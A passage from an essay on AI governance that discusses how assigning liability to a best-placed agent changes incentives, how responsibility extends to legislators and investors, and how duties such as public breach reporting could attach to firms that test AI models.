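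Critch and Russell suggest that automated processes may sometimes cause harm because nobody is responsible for them. Suppose four companies contribute to a system that will cause $100 million of damage, and any one of them could prevent it by spending $30 million. If a court would divide the damage equally, each company expects to pay $25 million, so none has a financial reason to act. If the court would instead make the company best placed to prevent the harm pay for all of it, that company would spend the $30 million. In this case, assigning responsibility to an agent changes the structure, and it works whichever company is best placed to prevent the harm.

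The agent-agnostic view also holds more people responsible for an outcome. If a process would have continued under any chief executive, those who could have changed its rules, including legislators, investors and companies that lobbied against regulation, share responsibility for leaving them as they were. Shah and colleagues reasonably say that a developer can't easily create new institutions, but a developer can support or oppose them, and its influence grows with its size.

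Duties can also belong to roles and bind whoever fills them. Martin noted that the breaches left questions of legal liability, disclosure and containment unanswered. A law could require any firm that tests AI models to report a breach to the public within a fixed number of days, and it would apply to Irregular, its competitors and whoever replaced them.
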